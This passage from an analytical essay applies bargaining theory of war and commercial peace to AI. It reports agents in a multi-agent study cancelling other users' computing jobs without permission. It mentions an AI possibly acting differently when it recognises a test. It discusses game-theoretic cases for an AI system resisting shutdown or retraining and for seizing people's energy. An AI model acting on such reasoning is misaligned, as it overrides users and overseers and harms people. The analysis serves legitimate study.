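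Most of these tests involve one or two countries. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varies the number of powers in a repeated game where everyone gains from restraint but each player may gain more by attacking first. Making the game multipolar raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. The models differed greatly in how warlike they were, but the increase did not depend on any one of them. Wars often broke out early, before the players had much chance to learn about each other.

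This fits the theoretical finding that peace is harder to arrange among three or more players. But a simpler explanation may be that more players means more potential attackers. If each player had an independent 10 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of at least one war would be 19 percent with two players and 34 percent with four, even though no player had become more aggressive.

### Agents that share a resource

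AI agents already bargain over more ordinary things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies what happens when several people each send an agent to use the same limited resource. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. In each scenario, the study compares a single agent that serves everybody with a team in which each person has a separate agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models tested, when the separate agents could message each other.

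| Setting | One agent for everybody | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Software queue (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, patient's details arrive in several calls (success rate) | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, patient's details arrive in one call (success rate) | 83% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team did. Some requests were generous, such as a traveller's offer to pay more than an equal share of the rent. Nobody had a reason to refuse such an offer, yet the final booking often didn't reflect it.

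The causes included unseen messages and inaction, and had little to do with hidden strength or broken promises. In the group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. At the clinic, where agents could read shared notes, teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could, for four of the five models.

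The closest thing to an attack was when agents cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without permission. The GPT and Qwen models did this about 4 to 7 times per trial, Claude Sonnet 5 did it about once every two trials, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged whether the other users had agreed, even in its own trials, and the researchers did not check its judgments against those of humans. Trials with this interference usually had better overall results, presumably because some of the cancelled jobs mattered less.

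The study is weak evidence for a singleton, even though one agent did better than many. The single agent was loyal to every user by design, and nobody can assume that of a ruler of the world. The separate agents also did very well once they had better rules. Three added instructions raised Opus 5's success at the clinic from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents needed no leader once they all knew the order of priority.

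Someone still had to write those rules, and the agents had to follow them. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders and bookings that Opus 5 had failed. It succeeded in 73 percent of them when it was blocked from buying until it had read its messages, compared with 46 percent when it just tried again. A company that runs a booking service can impose a check like this, but rival AI powers would have to agree on one, and each would want to know that the others had not found a way around it.

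Agents built alike may also make the same mistake together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, asked groups of 50 GPT agents to choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey grew from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way, but less completely.

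People did better by doing the opposite. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 humans, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the humans' averaged 44. The experiment didn't involve bargaining, but similar reasoning could cause trouble in a negotiation too. If two copies of the same model each concluded that the other would back down, both would commit to a high demand, and they would clash for the reason that worried Kokotajlo.

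### From present models to stronger ones

Some of these failures should become rarer as AI systems improve. For example, an agent doesn't need to be superintelligent to read its messages before it places an order. But in one version of Tingley's game, fighting was B's best choice. If both players calculated perfectly and cared only about money, B would never reject the first offer in the game that was likely to end, whereas the students rejected it 51 percent of the time. In the game that was likely to continue, B would always reject it, whereas the students did so 63 percent of the time. Better reasoning would therefore prevent wars that come from mistakes, but make preventive war more certain when neither side could commit itself to a deal.

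The experiment provides hints of this. The students moved towards both predictions with practice. Tingley also had members of a game theory class play the version in which B should fight, some before a lecture on repeated games and some after it. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but this estimate was uncertain enough that the lecture may have had no effect.

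*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a related problem among small language models competing for a shared resource. More sophisticated agents could leave the group worse off when the resource was scarce, but they hardly ever overloaded it when it was plentiful. Each agent had to decide separately, without knowing how much of the resource there was or how many others wanted it, so more intelligent agents might do much better if they could exchange this information and negotiate.

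These tests made little use of the abilities that give optimists the most hope. Payne's players could announce a move but could not bind themselves to it, and the agents in *Worse Together* could send messages but could not inspect each other's code. A more direct test would have language models write programs that read each other's code before acting, as in Tennenholtz's game. Researchers could then count how often the programs found a good deal, exploited a partner that always cooperated, or committed themselves to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk found that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, which is a reason not to expect too much from them yet. Even if the results were good, each side would still need to verify that the program it reads really controls the other side's weapons.

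The models in these experiments also have nothing real to lose. Payne told one side that its leader was cautious and the other that its leader was unpredictable and willing to take risks, and the models played those parts. This makes the results more relevant to AI agents that advise or negotiate for people, which would also be following instructions. An AI system with its own goals would care about losing the resources it needed to achieve them, which might make it more careful than a model playing a president. It might also recognise that it was being tested and make concessions that it would never make in a real crisis.

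## How trade affects the chance of war

The players in these experiments had little to lose by fighting. Countries that trade with each other could lose customers, suppliers and investments if they went to war. According to the *commercial peace* thesis, this makes war between them less likely. Montesquieu argued in the eighteenth century that trade naturally leads to peace, because one country has an interest in buying and the other in selling.

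The British writer Norman Angell gave the idea its most famous form in *The Great Illusion* (1910), which argues that conquest is no longer profitable. According to the summary in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Angell argued that if an invading German army seized all the gold in the Bank of England, the financial system was so interconnected that it would collapse, and Germany would lose a thousand times more than it gained.

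An army can carry off grain and cattle, but wealth that consists of credit and business relationships largely disappears when someone seizes it. In Fearon's $100 example, war is worth $30 to each side. If the fighting destroyed half the prize, war would be worth only $5 to each.

According to World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, Angell called war irrational but thought it could still happen because so many people believed that military power brought prosperity. He complained that millions would put their energy into battleships and armies while barely dozens would work on changing these ideas. Many readers have taken him to mean that war had become impossible, and Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, describes it as a standard criticism that 1914 proved him wrong. But the First World War is no evidence against his view that conquest doesn't pay. It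 does show that this fact offers little protection if leaders don't believe it or care more about something else.

### Why a higher cost may not bring peace

War disrupts trade. *Trade in the shadow of war*, a survey by the economist Mathias Thoenig (2024), cites a study by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor covering 1870 to 1997. They found that during a war, trade between enemies fell by 85 percent and their trade with neutral countries fell by 12 percent. Trade took about ten years to recover. Lost trade cost the countries that fought the Second World War an average of 2.5 percent of their income, which raised the total cost of the war by roughly a third.

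Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, questioned whether it follows that trade makes war less likely. If trade makes B more reluctant to fight, A can demand more from B without provoking a war, so trade may also embolden A.

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) develop the objection in *Investing in the Peace* with a version of the same example. War would cost A $20 and B somewhere between nothing and $40, and only B knows its own cost. Suppose that trade is worth $10 to each side, and that both would lose it by fighting. B should be more willing to accept any given offer, but A knows this and can offer B $10 less. Gartzke and colleagues conclude that A's tougher demand cancels the effect of trade, so the chance of war stays the same.

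That conclusion depends on A cutting its offer by the full $10, but A would earn more on average by cutting it less. Suppose all of B's possible costs are equally likely. Without trade, A's best offer is $40, and B fights a quarter of the time. If trade is worth $10 to B and nothing to A, A's best offer falls only to $35, and B fights an eighth of the time. If trade is worth $10 to both, A also has more to lose if B refuses, so it keeps its offer at $40, and B never fights.

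Trade prevents wars in this example, but the side that depends on it more has to make concessions to keep the peace. Thoenig reaches a similar result with a more general model of negotiation, in which the side with more to lose concedes, on average, half the difference between what the two sides would lose in a war. Using trade data for 2018, he estimates that a major war would reduce consumption by 10 percent in the United States and 7.9 percent in China. The United States would therefore have to concede about 1 percent of its consumption to settle a dispute. Before 2000, when Americans bought less from China, China would have had to concede instead.

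These figures assume damage similar to that of past conventional wars. A nuclear war between the two countries would be so destructive that the loss of trade would hardly matter. Trade should deter most when the fighting itself costs little. If fighting costs each side $20, losing $10 of trade raises the total cost of war by half. If machines cut the cost of fighting to $2, the same loss makes war six times as expensive as the fighting alone.

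Trade could also discourage preventive war. If lost trade increased war's destruction from 20 to 30 percent of the stake, Powell's condition for war would require a shift in power of 43 percentage points instead of 25. But this assumes that the loss is permanent, and trade usually recovers. If a country values each year 5 percent less than the one before, losing trade for ten years is only about 40 percent as bad as losing it forever. A government that hoped to dominate its rival permanently might accept a temporary loss of trade.

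### Cutting trade to show resolve

Gartzke and colleagues think trade and investment also keep the peace by giving governments a costly way to signal their resolve without violence. Suppose B can cut its economic ties with A before A makes an offer. If B would rather fight than accept poor terms, it expects to lose those ties in a war anyway, so it gives up little by cutting them now. If B is bluffing, it would rather keep them. A can therefore take the cut as evidence that B is willing to fight, and make a better offer.

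The signal works only if governments can interrupt the exchange and doing so hurts the other side too. A country that harmed only itself would prove its resolve but weaken its position. Gartzke and colleagues expect international investment to work better than trade, because investors react quickly to political danger by moving their money or demanding higher returns.

Their first example is the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany and France quarrelled over Morocco. France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks, causing a financial crisis that threatened Germany's currency. In November Germany recognised Morocco as a French protectorate. Their other example is the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the canal, and the United States responded by selling pounds and threatening to block Britain's access to reserves at the International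 Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the day after the sales began.

Both cases show that financial pressure can work, but it is less clear that it worked as a signal. Britain probably stopped at Suez because it could not afford to continue, whatever it had learned about American resolve. The pressure also came after the invasion had started, so it shortened the war but did not prevent it. In the Agadir case, the same powers were at war with each other three years later.

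Another drawback is that a country that has cut its ties to make a point has less left to lose. Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo also found that pairs of liberal states had fewer military disputes but more disputes of other kinds. With economic ties, states may use sanctions and financial attacks in place of some fighting. That would be a real improvement, though the states would still be in conflict.

### Who gains from peace at home

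Trade can also change who influences a government. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that groups that profit from open markets can form ties across borders and strengthen each other's political influence at home, eventually making their region more peaceful. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a leader who depends on exporters has a larger share of what war puts at risk, and so a lower political bias.

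Companies that compete with imports may instead want war, because they can gain when it keeps out foreign goods. Thoenig thinks researchers have overlooked such lobbies. He also describes a study by Xiaohuan Lan and Ben Li, who found that foreign trade weakened nationalism in Chinese regions around the time China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. It remains unknown whether weaker nationalism led to fewer conflicts.

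A strong peace lobby can be dangerous if only one side has it. The political scientist Paul Papayoanou argues that business interests can stop a country satisfied with the status quo from standing up to an ambitious trading partner. The partner may then expect little resistance and demand more.

### What the statistics show

Large statistical studies of trade and conflict began with Solomon Polachek in 1980. He looked at 841 pairs of countries over ten years and found less conflict between those that depended on each other's trade. Many later studies found the same, and some of the most influential were by John Oneal and Bruce Russett. Their *Causes of Peace* (2001) extended their data to cover 1885 to 1992. According to Gartzke and colleagues, Oneal and Russett found that trade reduced disputes between neighbours more than democracy, economic growth or alliances did.

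Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found instead that countries with closer trade ties had more military disputes between 1870 and 1938. Her data contained 14,341 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year, with 270 disputes but only 14 wars.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured dependence. Barbieri used each partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett compared trade with the size of the economy. A nearly closed country that sold its few exports to one neighbour would look very dependent by her measure but hardly dependent by theirs. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2007) point out in *Make Trade not War?* that Barbieri also did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and also have more to fight over, so trade could appear to cause disputes that come from sharing a border.

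Gartzke and colleagues added investment and currency arrangements to the usual data for 1951 to 1985. For a typical pair of neighbours, the yearly chance that a military dispute would begin was 1.05 percent. It fell to 0.28 percent if openness to foreign capital and the level of foreign investment were both one standard deviation higher in each country. Trade itself had a clear effect only in the smaller samples that included investment data. Adding the financial variables also removed most of the apparent effect of democracy.

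In his 2007 article "The Capitalist Peace", Gartzke developed this last result into a broader argument that free capital markets, economic development and similar foreign-policy interests explain much of the peace that other scholars had credited to democracy.

The evidence that investment lowers the risk of war is suggestive but limited. The full statistical model in the 2001 study has only 2,133 observations because many countries lacked data, and the countries that publish good financial data may be unusual in other ways. The study also counts disputes but doesn't observe the signals that are supposed to prevent them. Gartzke and colleagues treat the lower risk as support for signalling because they think a higher cost of war should have no effect on that risk. In the example above a higher cost does have an effect, so their statistics are consistent with either signalling or the higher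 cost lowering the risk.

Most of this research concerns *militarised disputes*, which include threatening troop movements and minor clashes. Researchers use this broad category because there have been fewer than 150 wars between states since 1815, counting only those with at least 1,000 military deaths. A factor that prevents border skirmishes may not prevent a great-power war.

### Whether trade causes peace or peace causes trade

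Countries that get on well trade more, and firms avoid places where they expect fighting. Trade and peace would therefore go together even if trade prevented no wars. Morrow raised the related problem that if companies stop trading when they see a war coming, little trade remains to deter it.

Martin and colleagues tried several ways of isolating the effect of trade on disputes, using data for 1950 to 2000. They compared disputes with trade four years earlier, since a dispute cannot affect past trade unless people anticipated it. They also compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent factors such as a shared border or an old friendship. In this second comparison, the effect of trade between the two countries disappeared, but their trade with everyone else still made disputes more likely.

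They suspected that poor records of trade between enemies had hidden the first effect, so they looked for events that changed trade but had no direct connection with a quarrel between neighbours. From 1971, for example, the European Economic Community reduced its tariffs on goods from poor countries. This gave two poor neighbours more reason to trade with Europe, whatever their relations with each other. They also used changes in how close each pair was to large, growing economies. With these methods, they again found that trade between two countries reduced disputes and trade with others increased them.

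This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it still depends on the assumption that European tariffs affected disputes only through trade. That may not be entirely true, because richer countries can afford larger armies and may have more to lose from war. The simple claim that trade between two countries makes them less likely to fight each other also looks less secure than the earlier studies suggested, because one reasonable method showed no such effect.

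### Trade with everybody else

The effects that Martin and colleagues found are opposite because a country that can buy what it needs from many others loses less by fighting any one of them. Martin and colleagues used their estimates to calculate how often countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart would have had military disputes in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| Trade assumed for 2000 | Yearly chance of a military dispute |
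|---|---|
| Actual trade | 3.31% |
| Trade between the two countries at its 1970 level | 4.63% |
| Trade with all other countries at its 1970 level | 1.93% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 2.74% |

Globalisation increased both kinds of trade and on balance raised the risk by about a fifth, from 2.74 to 3.31 percent. The effect shrank quickly with distance. Disputes between countries more than 5,000 kilometres apart were so rare that trade made almost no difference. These results are therefore more relevant to India and Pakistan than to the United States and China.

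Jackson and Nei found that countries with more trading partners tended to fight fewer wars, which seems to contradict the finding by Martin and colleagues. But Jackson and Nei counted partners, while Martin and colleagues measured how much each pair of countries bought from the rest of the world. A country with more partners could have more countries willing to defend it, and could also depend less on any one enemy.

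In Thoenig's model, each percentage point of a country's spending that goes to imports from its rival adds about 0.46 points to the cost of a war between them. The effect of imports from neutral countries depends on whether those countries would keep selling to the aggressor. If they would, each point spent on their goods reduces the cost of war by about 0.05 points, because the imports partly make up for war damage to production at home. If they instead imposed sanctions so severe that trade with them became as difficult as trade with the enemy, each point would add about 0.38 points to the cost.

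In the version of the model without sanctions, if neighbouring countries with a dispute stopped all foreign trade, the average chance of a peaceful settlement would rise by 43 percentage points, while their consumption would fall by about 16 percent. Thoenig presents this as a way to understand the mechanism rather than as advice.

Trade agreements may also make war less likely in ways other than increasing trade. Thoenig reports that Vincent Vicard, studying the years 1950 to 1991, found that customs unions and common markets made disputes about two-thirds less likely to escalate into war. Ordinary free trade agreements had no such effect. The difference remained after Vicard allowed for how much the members traded, so the regular meetings and shared institutions of the closer unions probably helped. This fits Hanson's emphasis on common law better than it fits Angell's argument about conquest.

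### Trade that a country expects to lose

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care about the trade they expect in the future, so the current volume of trade can be a misleading guide to the chance of war. A country that depends heavily on trade has a strong reason to keep the peace as long as it expects trade to continue. If it expects its partners to cut it off, the same dependence may push it towards war.

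Suppose B could get $30 by fighting or accept a settlement worth $40. If it also expects $20 from future trade with A, peace is worth $60. But suppose B has closed its own mines and relies on A for oil and metals, and adjusting to the loss of this supply would cost $15. If B expects A to stop selling, peace is worth only $25, so B does better to fight. If B had never traded with A, peace would still be worth $40 and B would do better to settle. Dependence therefore makes B more peaceful when it expects trade to continue and more aggressive when it expects to be cut off.

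This is a commitment problem. B would accept a promise of future supplies, but A could break it once B's chance to attack had passed. Japan is the clearest example. It relied on American oil, the United States cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked in December. Roberto Bonfatti and Kevin O'Rourke (2018) model how fear of a blockade can lead a rising country to attack an established one, whereas in Powell's argument the attacker is usually the declining side. If AI agents could bind governments to keep selling, this reason for war would weaken. But each government would also lose the power to impose sanctions, which it might want to use to deter other attacks.

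Copeland's theory is harder to test than one about the volume of trade, because nobody can observe expectations directly. Historians can read what leaders wrote, but a leader who wants war for other reasons may also complain about unfair treatment in trade. The theory is most convincing when an outside event, such as an embargo, changes expectations before a government decides to fight.

### The test of 1914

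Europe's great powers traded heavily with each other in 1914 and went to war anyway, so trade alone does not guarantee peace. Their war is much weaker evidence against the claim that trade makes war less likely, since an unlikely war can still happen.

The war also started in a part of Europe where economic ties were weaker. Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that the economically connected western powers had settled their own crises, while the crisis that led to war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and drew in the others through their alliances. Austria-Hungary had once bought most of Serbia's exports, but it closed its border to Serbian livestock in 1906, and Serbia found other customers. By 1914 the two countries had much less trade to lose, as Martin and colleagues' theory would require.

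This defence has limits, because Germany and Britain were major trading partners and still fought each other. Papayoanou's argument may help explain how. Many London bankers wanted Britain to stay out, and the British government did not clearly threaten to intervene until very late in the crisis. If Germany's leaders took this to mean Britain would stay neutral, commercial ties weakened deterrence.

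Copeland points instead to German fears about the future. Germany needed foreign food, raw materials and markets, and its leaders worried that rival empires would shut it out. But Copeland also stresses that they feared Russia's growing army and railways. Both fears were reasons to go to war, so we can't tell from 1914 how much the fear of losing trade mattered. The safest conclusion is that trade made the war more expensive, but not by enough to make these governments back down.

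### Russia, Ukraine and Europe in 2022

Russia supplied more than 40 percent of the European Union's imported gas in 2021. Some European leaders had hoped that this trade would give Russia a reason to keep the peace, and its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 discredited that hope. But Russia did not attack the countries that bought most of its gas. Strictly understood, the commercial peace is the idea that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, and trade between Russia and Ukraine had been falling for years before the invasion.

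Russia took 25.7 percent of Ukraine's exports in 2012 but only 9.9 percent in 2016. Thoenig estimates that a major war with Russia would have cost Ukraine 18 percent of its consumption in the mid-1990s and less than 9 percent in 2018. In his model, the chance that the two countries would settle any dispute was 100 percent until 2014 and fell after that.

This fits the theory, but two things weaken it as a test. The fighting that began in 2014 caused part of the fall in trade, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The model also gives a 94 percent chance of a peaceful settlement in 2018, so it hardly predicts the invasion. Thoenig assumes that neither side values war or peace for its own sake. If the two sides together had been willing to give up about 4 percent of consumption to fight, the chance of settlement would have fallen to about one half. A Russian president determined to control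 Ukraine could easily account for that willingness, and even the largest plausible amount of trade might not have changed his mind.

Europe's trade with Russia also affected how much support Ukraine could expect. Europe would suffer if the gas stopped, so Russian leaders may have expected a weak European response. They had some reason to, since Europe had kept buying gas after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Morrow's objection applies well here, because Europe's dependence may have encouraged Russia more than Russia's dependence restrained it.

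Thoenig calculates that if every other country had been certain to impose severe sanctions, the chance of a settlement in 2018 would have risen from 94 to 100 percent. He acknowledges that governments struggle to make such a threat believable and that some would not take part. China and India, for example, kept buying large amounts of Russian oil after the invasion. The countries that would suffer most from imposing sanctions have the strongest reason to keep the threat vague, which makes it less effective.

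European governments responded to the war by finding other suppliers. That protects them from blackmail, but it also leaves Russia with less to lose from a conflict with them. Thoenig warns more generally that fear of war leads countries to trade less with their rivals, which removes a reason for peace and increases the fear. He estimates that full membership of the European single market would have made Ukraine 4.4 percent richer in 2018, but by shifting its trade further away from Russia it would have cut the chance of settling a dispute peacefully from 94 to about 83 percent.

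## Whether advanced AI economies would still need one another

Trade can discourage war only if both sides gain from it and war would destroy those gains. Today those gains depend heavily on human work, such as that of foreign engineers and the people who make imported goods. If machines could do that work anywhere, countries might lose less by fighting each other, and AI systems might lose less by fighting people.

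### What automation would do to trade between states

Many goods cross borders because wages differ. Suppose a shirt costs $4 to make in a poor country, $1 to ship, and $9 to make in a rich country. The rich country imports it and saves $4. If robots could make the shirt for $3 in either country, the rich country would save the $1 shipping cost by making its own.

Other reasons to trade would remain. Under *comparative advantage*, even a country that produces everything more efficiently than its neighbour gains by using its limited factories and energy for what it does best and buying the rest. Countries also save money by sharing large facilities. If a chip factory costs $20 billion and can supply four countries, each pays $5 billion to share it and wastes $15 billion by building its own. But if AI made an economy ten times larger, that waste would be a tenth as large a share of its income,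 and a government worried about depending on others might willingly pay it. Countries would also still want minerals from abroad, unless AI found substitutes.

But the trade that survived might do less to keep the peace. Suppose a country earns $100, with $70 from its people's work and $30 from its land, mines and machines. If the people refuse to work for an invader, the invader gets only $30. If people contributed just $10 and machines did the rest, the invader could get $90. It could also bring in its own AI systems to run the mines, and keep trading with other countries. The objection to Garett Jones's argument was that machines weaken the reason to spare workers, and it therefore applies to conquest between states too.

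Angell's example of the Bank of England applies poorly to an economy whose wealth lies in mines and machines, because a mine keeps its value under an occupying army much better than a bank does. Defenders could build machines that stop working without the right key, but the occupier would still have the ore.

### Chips, rare earths and the export controls of 2026

For now, AI makes the great powers depend more on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines it needs to print the finest circuits. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some of these 17 metals are essential for the magnets in electric cars and missiles.

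In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can use it to watch its rivals or cut them off. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money, and SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012. On this view, a country's vulnerability depends on whether it can do without a particular hub, and its total volume of trade is a poor guide to that.

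The newest American chip controls aim to stop Chinese companies from getting round earlier limits by renting chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that controls exports, issued the rule in November 2026 (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

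American policy had been looser months earlier. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that officials had approved licences for that many chips by the end of May, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion worth of chips under licence in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Neither country could safely rely on a trade that changes this quickly.

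China has similar tools. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed licences for seven rare earths. That October, China announced wider controls that also covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign products containing American chip technology. It suspended the wider controls after a summit with Trump. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

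### How a choke point can restrain a rival or provoke it

A supplier that a rival cannot replace gives a government a *choke point*. In November 2026 the United States and China could each have used one against the other. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials prepared for a Chinese response to the chip rule. China's Commerce Ministry soon warned of countermeasures. But a week later China extended another suspension, of limits on selling minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

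This looks like mutual restraint, since China did not carry out its threat. It could also be a negotiating tactic, because short extensions keep the threat available while the two governments discuss a longer trade deal.

Choke points tend to lose their power as rivals look for substitutes. Suppose B buys an essential good from A. A cut-off would cost B $30, while building its own supply would cost $12. B keeps buying from A as long as it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 40 percent. Each new threat from A makes B think a cut-off is more likely, and once B has its own supply, A's threats no longer work. If AI reduced the cost of building that supply to $3, B would build it once it thought the chance of a cut-off was above 10 percent. A would then have a reason to use its choke point early, much as a declining power has a reason to fight early.

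Taiwan is a special case because the chip factories that both sides depend on are in the disputed territory itself. A Chinese invasion would probably ruin them, which gives China a reason not to invade. American export controls may slow China's AI, but they also weaken this reason. If Taiwan's chips are worth $20 to China when it can buy them freely but only $5 under the controls, the controls reduce China's loss from ruined factories by $15. The United States would still lose its own supply, which a Chinese leader worried about American AI might count as a benefit.

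### A game between people and AI systems

AI systems with their own goals might have even less reason to trade with people than automated countries have to trade with each other. Salib and Goldstein begin their case for AI rights with a game in which people and an AI system each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. To attack is to try to remove the other side permanently. An attack by people includes shutting the AI system down or retraining it.

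| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think this describes the situation under present law, which treats an AI system as its maker's property. A company whose system shares 40 percent of the company's goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent, which gives the existing system a reason to resist.

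The conclusion depends on these payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, because it might fail or would destroy too much, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Forbidding people to shut AI systems down might not help by itself. People could keep a system running but make it work mostly for them. The system will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone only if they get more than 3,000. Both can get enough if winning a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. Even when both can get enough, people gain by withdrawing the protection later, so the AI system has little reason to trust it.

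Contracts are different because both sides gain from keeping them. A court could enforce a deal in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing power, but it could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since it might not survive the breach. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. Property rights let the AI system keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects it from theft and deliberate damage.

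Peace then becomes stable, but war is stable too, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack than to wait. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would show AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

The count of 1,667 also assumes that distant gains are worth as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but with enough discounting no number would be sufficient. If the two sides make one exchange a day and value next year's gains at less than about 80 percent of today's, all their future trade is worth less than 5,000. At a hundred exchanges a day, even very impatient parties would prefer to trade, provided each exchange stays valuable. An AI system deciding whether to attack compares the attack with the trade still to come, so past trade doesn't protect humans once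 their help has become nearly worthless.

### When a worker uses more than the work is worth

Salib and Goldstein argue that human help could remain valuable even if AI systems did everything better. They give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She gains by paying an accountant $300 to do it, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI system might hire people to maintain its computers so it could do more valuable work.

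Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from such a deal, but only if the worker is there to make it. Suppose an AI system earns $5 from each unit of energy it uses for research. A person needs 10 units a day to live and can do a maintenance job that would take a robot 1 unit. If the person already has those 10 units, the AI system gains $2 by paying $3 for the job, and the person gains too. But if it took the person's energy, it would earn another $50 a day and lose only the $2 gain from the trade. Unless taking the energy cost it at least $48 a day, it would do better to let the person starve.

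The AI system wouldn't have to steal anything, either. A person who owned no energy would have to pay $50 a day for it but could earn no more than $5 a day by working.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and answer that people may not need whatever AI systems are shortest of. Suppose chips are scarce but energy is so plentiful that an extra unit earns the AI system only 10 cents. Taking the person's energy would then bring in $1. If a robot doing the maintenance would tie up chips worth $5, hiring the person for $3 saves $2, so the AI system gains more by keeping its worker than by taking the energy. They add that a very capable AI system might end an energy shortage by developing fusion power.

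The economics writer Noah Smith has made a similar argument about human wages, but he allows an exception if energy can be turned into more computing power. It could then be profitable to starve people and build more AI. Chip scarcity therefore protects people only as long as AI systems can't make more chips with the land and energy that people need.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much protection exchange can provide. An AI system that cares nothing for people will give them at most the share of output it would lose without them. If it could produce 95 percent as much alone, people can get no more than 5 percent of all resources. Whether that leaves them as well off as before AI depends on how much more productive AI makes resources in human hands. Mohseni calculates that if resources become ten times as productive, people need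 10 percent of them to be as well off as before, so 5 percent is too little. If resources become thirty times as productive, people need only 3.3 percent, and a deal could leave them better off.

People can also demand more if they can do damage. Suppose they could destroy 6 percent of the AI system's output. Together with the 5 percent they contribute, this could just support a claim to the 10 percent they need. But if output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same size, they could threaten only 0.6 percent of it.

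Mohseni shows that if an AI system can buy identical help from several groups of people, the groups undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Only a group that controls something irreplaceable keeps its bargaining power. A few people who controlled the supply of chips might therefore do very well, while everybody else depended on their goodwill.

Barnett replies that an AI system that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that this holds if the system can get everything it wants without using what people have. But if its goals have no natural limit, it will want their land and energy too, and it could outbid them. Mohseni assumes without proof that better AI systems will need people less and be harder to hurt. If new jobs for people kept appearing, trade could protect them for much longer.

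### Whether AI systems would respect human property

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems that own property have a stake in the rules that protect it. An AI system that helps to rob people has to worry that others will rob it next, and that nobody will invest while property is unsafe. This argument would hold even if people did nothing useful.

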